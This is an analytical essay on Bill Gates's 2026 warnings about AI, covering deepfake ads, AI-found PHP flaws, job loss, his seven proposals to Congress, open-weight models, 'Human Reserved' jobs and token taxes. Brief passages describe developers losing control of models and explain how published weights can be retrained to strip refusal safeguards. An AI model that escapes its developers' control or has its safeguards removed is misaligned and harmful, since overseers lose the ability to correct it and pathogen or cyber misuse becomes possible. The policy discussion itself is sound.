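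The best defense of Gates's argument starts with nuclear weapons. They arrived suddenly and could do irreversible harm, yet governments agreed on treaties and inspections without first fighting an all-out nuclear war. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, cited the same success when he asked for the same level of effort on AI. There may also be time for that effort. In Popular Science's *Bill Gates Fears A.I., But A.I. Researchers Know Better*, a response to Gates's earlier worries, the AI entrepreneur Dileep George said that nobody would create superintelligence suddenly or by accident. Gates also claimed less than his essay's title suggests, since he covered only near-term risks and told people to move fast.

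Given this reply, a modest version of the argument still holds. People have sometimes controlled very dangerous technologies when they worked hard at it, though with nuclear weapons they probably had some luck as well. That history is a reason to start working on AI's risks, but it gives little reason to expect success. In 2026 Gates himself rejected the comparison with personal computers.

### Deepfakes in the 2026 midterms

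The US midterm elections of November 2026 tested some of Gates's hopes about deepfakes. Campaigns and their allies spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads, according to Nieman Lab's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads* (2026). That was over 3,000 times as much as in 2024, which implies a 2024 total of about $60,000. Groups affiliated with the Republican Party produced about 90% of the ads.

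Many of these ads were not deepfakes. *Fortune*'s *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (2026) described uses ranging from substitutes for stock footage to a fabricated monologue by a Senate candidate in Texas. By 11 October the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had found 220 videos made at least partly with AI. More than 70% did not disclose its use.

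The labels that Gates asked for in 2023 were mostly missing. He had imagined an anonymous forgery that journalists would need hours to disprove, but much of the AI-made material in 2026 came from campaigns and political groups that paid to promote it. A detector helps little when an ad's makers are known and choose not to label it. It is still unclear whether voters have become harder to fool, as email users did, because these counts measure what campaigns made and spent, not what viewers believed.

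### Defenders, attackers and the PHP flaws

Events in October 2026 gave more support to Gates's hope for cyber defense. Security researchers using OpenAI and Google models to check the code of PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites, found two critical flaws. PHP's developers released emergency fixes on 21 October, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026). Defenders used AI to find the flaws and fixed them before any known mass attack, which is almost exactly what Gates had recommended.

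The race was still close. News of the flaws leaked early, and many people feared that attackers would use AI to exploit them before they were fixed. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) reported that the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites. By 26 October attackers had broken into a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers, but SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026) found no reports of mass exploitation.

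One success doesn't show that defenders will usually win. Researchers publish the flaws they find, while a criminal who finds one first has good reason to keep it secret, so the public record makes defenders look more successful than they are. AI also speeds up finding flaws more than repairing them, because the owners of millions of websites still have to install each fix. Gates had also become less confident by then. In August, according to Axios, he was warning of cyber risks he considered unprecedented.

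## The 2026 warnings and the proposals to Congress

In his January 2026 letter, *Optimism with Footnotes*, Gates still called himself an optimist. He expected AI to speed up progress in health, climate and education, but he also saw two big challenges in the next decade: people who would use AI to do harm, and disruption to the job market.

Gates had warned in a 2015 TED talk that the world was not ready for a pandemic. By 2026 he thought a natural outbreak was a smaller risk than a non-government group designing a biological weapon with open-source AI tools, which anyone can download and change. He wrote that AI had made software developers at least twice as efficient, but that cheaper code also increases demand for code, so the overall effect on jobs was hard to model. He wanted people to use 2026 to prepare.

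By 26 August, Gates thought hardly anyone had planned for the arrival of AI. "There is no plan to ease the entry into the AI era," he wrote, as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Bill Gates calls for creation of global body*. *High tech leader demands restraints on AI*, an abridged reprint of his August essay, describes three risks.

The first warning was about permanent job loss. American unemployment reached about 25% in 1933 and eventually fell as the economy recovered. Gates thought AI might not cause that much unemployment, but that a recovery would not bring the jobs back. He thought entry-level and mid-level jobs were most at risk, and that most of the new jobs would require skills that take years to learn. He expected robots to start competing for some work in construction and hospitality by 2030. He also expected competition to speed up automation, because a company that automates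 and cuts its prices forces its rivals to follow.

The second risk was that AI would make criminals more capable. A model that helps a company find and fix a software flaw can also help a thief exploit it. The cybersecurity experts Gates knew feared that attackers were gaining abilities faster than defenders could fix the weaknesses. He thought governments would gain power too, through autonomous weapons and cheap surveillance.

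The third was harm to children. Gates had few friends as a boy and learned to get on with different kinds of people through hard work and his mother's help. He doubted he would have made the effort with an AI companion that was always available and never got mad at him. The worry is plausible, but his own childhood is weak evidence for it. He also cited a preliminary study that linked heavier AI use to weaker critical thinking. The link doesn't show which came first, since people who dislike thinking hard may also use AI more.

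Gates was more pessimistic in interviews than in the essay, where he wrote that AI would be either "the greatest equalizer ever invented, or the worst source of injustice". He told Axios that "on the current course and speed" there was "a very high chance of a net negative outcome".

### Why Gates changed his mind

Gates told GeekWire that people in the AI industry had said for years that they would stop and think hard before going further if AI made it easier to build a bioweapon or launch a cyberattack, if people became emotionally dependent on machines, if large numbers of jobs disappeared, or if developers lost control of the technology. "We're in the process of crossing every single one of those thresholds," he said, adding that almost nobody was saying so publicly.

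Gates's view of loss of control had changed the most. In July 2023 he had set the question aside as a distraction from nearer risks, and he had expected it to be a problem "many years from now". But The Next Web's *How Bill Gates uses AI* quoted him as saying "we're seeing lack of control" already. He had been listening to Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety group Redwood Research, who said on a podcast that developers understand less of what happens inside their models as the models become more capable.

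The phrase "in the process of crossing" is imprecise, and AI is not equally close to all five thresholds. According to *The most dangerous thing* (Constantin, 2026), Gates told the journalist Ezra Klein in September that AI had crossed the biology and cyberattack thresholds early in 2026. The jobs threshold is the easiest to check with public figures, which suggest that AI has not yet crossed it.

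His view of the personal computer as a guide to AI changed too:

- March 2023, Gates on AI and the graphical interface: "I've seen two demonstrations of technology that struck me as revolutionary."
- December 2026, Gates on the comparison with personal computers and the internet: "That analogy is totally misleading."

These statements contradict each other less than they seem to. Gates already thought in 2023 that AI would change the world more and faster than the PC had (Hetzner, 2023, *Bill Gates predicts A.I. will change the world more and faster*). In 2026 he rejected the claim that AI would be "transformative, but neither radical nor rapid". He reversed himself more clearly on jobs. In July 2023 he had expected AI to affect them about as much as the PC did, but by 2026 he thought it could replace the human thinking that earlier generations of new jobs had depended on, so his argument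 from precedent no longer worked for employment.

### Seven steps in a hundred days

Gates called for legislation in an interview in late September, which KSL's *Bill Gates joins calls for AI safeguards, including legislation* reported. His letter of 4 December told Congress what to put in it. Stan (2026), in *Bill Gates wants Congress to vet AI models and favour hiring people*, listed the seven steps in his order:

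1. Lawmakers and their staff should use AI in their own work, for example to analyze bills and budgets.
2. Congress should fund trials of AI in public services and keep human help available.
3. One office in the executive branch should direct AI policy across all agencies.
4. The government should track job losses, start retraining people now and change tax rules to favor employment.
5. Developers should share safety evaluations before releasing their most advanced models and report serious incidents, and regulators should have the power to enforce limits.
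6. AI companions for minors should meet federal standards, including age checks.
7. The country should strengthen its cyber and biological defenses and build an early warning system that uses AI.

The first two steps would increase the use of AI, so the program does not reflect opposition to the technology. Gates argued that only the federal government could act on jobs at the necessary scale. According to Marsano, Gates cited as precedents the work programs of the Great Depression, the G.I. Bill that educated veterans after the Second World War, and the trillions of dollars spent during COVID.

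Gates also endorsed recent proposals by Anthropic's Dario Amodei and by OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, according to Fried. In August he had written that AI companies should not lead on these questions because deciding them is not the companies' role in a democracy. He can agree with their ideas without letting them decide, but Congress should still check whether rules that the biggest developers like would also keep out smaller competitors.

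### Rules for the most powerful models

In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that asks AI developers to let the government test their strongest models up to 30 days before public release. The order bars officials from turning the testing into a licensing system. Gates asked GeekWire what threshold the tests were meant to check and what would happen when a model crossed it. "The whole thing seems so empty to me," he said. He wants to make pre-release evaluation mandatory and give regulators the power to act on the results.

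He also wants Congress to prohibit the release of sufficiently powerful models in forms that let people remove their safeguards. A developer can train a model to refuse to help with a pathogen. If the model runs only on the developer's computers, the developer can keep that safeguard in place and watch for misuse. But if the developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, other people can retrain it to stop refusing, and nobody can recall the copies. Unless someone invents safeguards that survive retraining, the rule would effectively ban publishing the weights of the most powerful models.

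Such a ban would hurt researchers and small companies, which use free models because they can inspect and adapt them. Congress also cannot stop a developer in another country from publishing one. This is probably why Gates asked for cooperation with China on cyber and biological risks, with progress by the time Trump hosts the G7 summit in 2027.

The question Gates put to the White House also applies to his own plan, since someone has to decide which models are "sufficiently powerful". He told GeekWire that monitoring should be mandatory for any model, free or commercial, that can design new molecules, which is one possible answer. Drug researchers need such models, so monitoring them makes more sense than a ban.

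For the longer term, Gates proposed an international organization that would borrow from nuclear inspections, aviation rules and the agreements that protect the ozone layer. He thought existing U.S. agencies would each see only part of the problem, since a labor department, for example, might understand the job market but not the safety risks.

Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist at the University of Washington and founding chief executive of the Allen Institute for AI, replied in GeekWire that Gates says new institutions will take years but also that there is no time to move slowly. Etzioni would start with existing regulators, such as the Food and Drug Administration for AI in diagnosis and the Federal Trade Commission for fraud. That is good advice for harms these agencies already handle. But reviewing whether a general-purpose model could help start a pandemic differs from approving a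 medical product, so Gates's case for a new body is strongest on biology.

CTV News expected significant pushback from many in Silicon Valley and the Trump administration, who blame "doomer" attitudes for AI's bad reputation. Gates answers that industry leaders share his fears but keep quiet because they are trying to raise trillions of dollars. He told GeekWire that every leader he knew was worried, "basically everybody but Elon". Readers cannot check these private conversations, and worried executives can be wrong, but his account weakens the charge that only outsiders who don't understand AI are afraid of it.

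Other critics want stricter limits on AI than Gates does. Two days before his letter, Randi Weingarten, president of the American Federation of Teachers, demanded an immediate pause on developing AI systems that pose catastrophic risks. Gates opposed a pause in 2023. In August 2026 he wrote that he would "likely support" a credible plan to slow AI down globally, but he didn't expect anyone to produce one.

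On 3 December, Gates said on stage that significant cyberattacks would make headlines every week for years (Bragg, 2026, *Bill Gates warns major cyberattacks could become a weekly reality*). He hoped they would make the country "wake up". People will be able to check this forecast within months, unlike most of his warnings.

### AI companions for children

Gates asked Congress for age verification and a ban on AI companions designed to replace human relationships. China already has stricter rules. Gates noted in August that the country bans designs that foster emotional dependence and prohibits virtual relatives and romantic partners for minors.

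A ban based on what a product is designed for would be hard to enforce, because a company can call its AI companion a study aid. Testing whether a product will act as a 13-year-old's boyfriend is easier. Age checks also have a drawback, since adults may have to prove their age to use the same products.

### Will new jobs replace the old ones?

Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, thinks Gates is wrong about employment. Pringle's *‘I’m in favor of taxes,’ says Nvidia’s Jensen Huang* (2026) quoted him arguing that more productive companies "don't lay off people, they hire more people", because they want to grow. He expects AI to disrupt many jobs but to create more than it destroys, including work for the electricians and plumbers who build data centers. Nvidia sells the chips in those data centers, so he has a financial interest in this view.

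Gates accepts that this happened with earlier technologies. He expects it to happen in part with software, where lower costs will create new demand as long as people remain better at some tasks, such as design. But if AI can do the extra work, companies can grow without hiring. Gates told *The New York Times* that AI would spread across the whole economy and leave little room for one industry to absorb people who had lost jobs in another.

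The evidence so far partly supports both sides. Etzioni cited an August 2026 update from Stanford's Digital Economy Lab on workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. Their employment was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with that of their peers in less exposed work, compared with a gap of 15% a year earlier. The same researchers saw no widespread displacement across the economy, and American unemployment was 4.1% in July.

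Etzioni concluded that the damage consists of jobs that companies never advertise. That would fit both findings, because a small group of young people can struggle to find work without moving the national rate much. Part of the gap could have other causes, such as weak hiring in technology after the pandemic boom. The figures are consistent with the early stage of what Gates fears, but they don't show whether the losses will spread to older workers and other occupations.

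### Human Reserved

Even if machines become as capable as Gates expects, societies could keep some work for people. He calls such work "Human Reserved" and compares it to a nature reserve, where people could build but choose not to. The idea came partly from the caregivers of his father, who died of Alzheimer's disease in 2020. They knew when his father was hungry even when he could not say so.

Axios' *Bill Gates wants to keep some jobs off-limits to AI* (2026) described two forms of job protection from AI. Permanent protection would cover work in which a human presence matters, such as childcare or jury service. Temporary protection would help workers who can't realistically change careers. Gates's example was a 55-year-old who has worked in construction all his life and would not find a job in elder care fulfilling. In education and mental health care, a person would stay in charge and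 use AI to do more.

In the December letter, Gates named teaching as a job that Congress might reserve for people. The Next Web's *Bill Gates proposes ‘Human Reserved’ jobs and a tax on AI tokens* pointed out that a year earlier he had predicted AI would replace doctors and teachers within a decade. The two views are compatible, since he can think machines will be able to teach and still want people to do it.

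Gates admits he doesn't know who should choose the jobs reserved for people, how to stop companies from cheating, or how to handle trade when one country lets robots make a product and another doesn't. The trade problem is worst for factory work, because customers can import cheaper goods from a country that automates. Nursing home care is easier to reserve for people because it has to be provided where the residents live.

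But there may not be enough people to do it. Etzioni pointed out that American home health and personal care aides earn a median of $34,900 a year, and that official projections show about 765,000 openings annually through 2034. He argued that if the law reserved care for humans, families who could pay more would get the aides and others would go without. He would raise caregivers' pay and let machines cover the hours when nobody is there. He cited ElliQ, an AI companion that an 85-year-old woman uses in her home, and disclosed that he is on the board of the company that makes it. Gates's mixed model could allow this if the rules reserved the caregiver's role for humans without banning every machine from the home.

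In interviews, Gates also put a limit on how much work could be reserved for people. He told GeekWire he had worked with Claude on ways to reserve 40%, with shorter workdays and earlier retirement to share out the remaining work. He told Axios that 40% was "very extreme" and "as high as I can get".

### The tax on tokens and robots

Gates first proposed a robot tax in February 2017. *Bill Gates Says Robots Should Be Taxed Like Workers* (Morris, 2017) quotes his argument that the government taxes the income of a factory worker who does $50,000 worth of work, so it should tax a robot that does the same work at a similar level. That month the European Parliament passed a resolution on robotics, without such a tax, by 396 votes to 123.

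In 2026 Gates added tokens to his proposal and made a second argument. An employer pays payroll tax on wages but can usually write off a robot immediately as a business expense, so the tax system "nudges you toward replacing people with machines".

In an invented example, a company can pay a worker $50,000 a year or spend $50,000 a year on a machine that does the same work.

| | Worker | Machine |
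|---|---|---|
| Wages or machine cost | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Employer payroll tax at 7.65% | $3,825 | $0 |
| Cost before profit tax | $53,825 | $50,000 |
| Cost after deduction at a 21% profit tax | $42,522 | $39,500 |

The company can deduct wages and payroll tax as well as the cost of the machine, so the gap in this example comes from payroll tax, not the write-off. An immediate write-off saves a company from having to spread the deduction over the machine's life, but companies already deduct wages as they pay them. Gates is right that the system favors the machine, but his contrast makes the advantage look bigger than it is.

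The example also shows that a modest tax would do little once machines become much cheaper than workers. Gates imagined a $10-an-hour robot replacing a $20-an-hour worker. With payroll tax, the worker costs $21.53 an hour, so a tax on the robot would have to be about 115% to make the two cost the same. Gates claimed only that a tax would slow the change "a little" and raise money for retraining and a stronger safety net. The case for the tax as a source of revenue is better, because governments lose income tax and payroll tax when people lose their jobs.

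Many economists object to taxing a tool of production because it makes everything made with the tool more expensive. They would rather let companies automate, tax the resulting income and use the money to help those who lose out. According to Manufacturing Dive, the International Federation of Robotics, an industry association, has said a robot tax would "solve a problem that does not exist" because automation creates jobs. Gates concedes that the tax is inefficient, but he thinks work gives people more than pay and that a society made richer by AI can afford some waste to protect it. This is a fair reply if people can't get the same dignity and company elsewhere, but it doesn't show that a tax is the cheapest way to keep them employed.

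Etzioni supports the robot tax, but in an interview with ABC News he compared the token tax to "taxing keystrokes on a typewriter". He said a class that studies calculus with an AI tutor all day might use more tokens than a model that replaces a 40-person call center. He also noted that the price of matching GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, fell 280-fold in about two years, so a tax tied to token prices might bring in less and less. Companies could also avoid the tax by running models on their own machines or buying from abroad.

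His point about prices is the weakest of these, because use may grow faster than prices fall. The other two are serious. Gates wants to exempt purely beneficial uses such as cheaper medicine and education, but a tax office can't easily tell from a token count whether a model was teaching a student or doing a laid-off clerk's work. In December he asked Congress more broadly for tax rules that favor employment. Lawmakers could do that by cutting payroll taxes. This would close the gap in the example without counting tokens, but they would need to replace the lost revenue.

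### What he still expects for poor countries

Gates told GeekWire that he expects AI to do more good than harm in the poorest countries. Doctors, teachers and farm advisers are scarce there, so AI would often provide help that people would otherwise not get. He expects the fastest effects in agriculture. Many farmers there lack reliable weather forecasts and advice on seeds and crop diseases, and he thinks AI will soon give them better advice than the richest farmers get today. Farmers still need money to act on the advice, and the $1.4 billion that the Gates Foundation has committed to help them cope with extreme weather could pay for some of what they need.

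In January, Gates reported that deaths of children under five rose from 4.6 million in 2024 to 4.8 million in 2025, the first increase this century, and blamed cuts in aid from rich countries. Even if a chatbot can diagnose a child's malaria, someone still has to supply the drugs to treat it.

He also expects job losses to reach rich countries first. That seems likely for robots, which save companies less money where wages are low, but less certain for office work done over the internet. Gates named phone support among the jobs AI may affect earliest, and India and the Philippines employ many people who answer calls for companies in rich countries.
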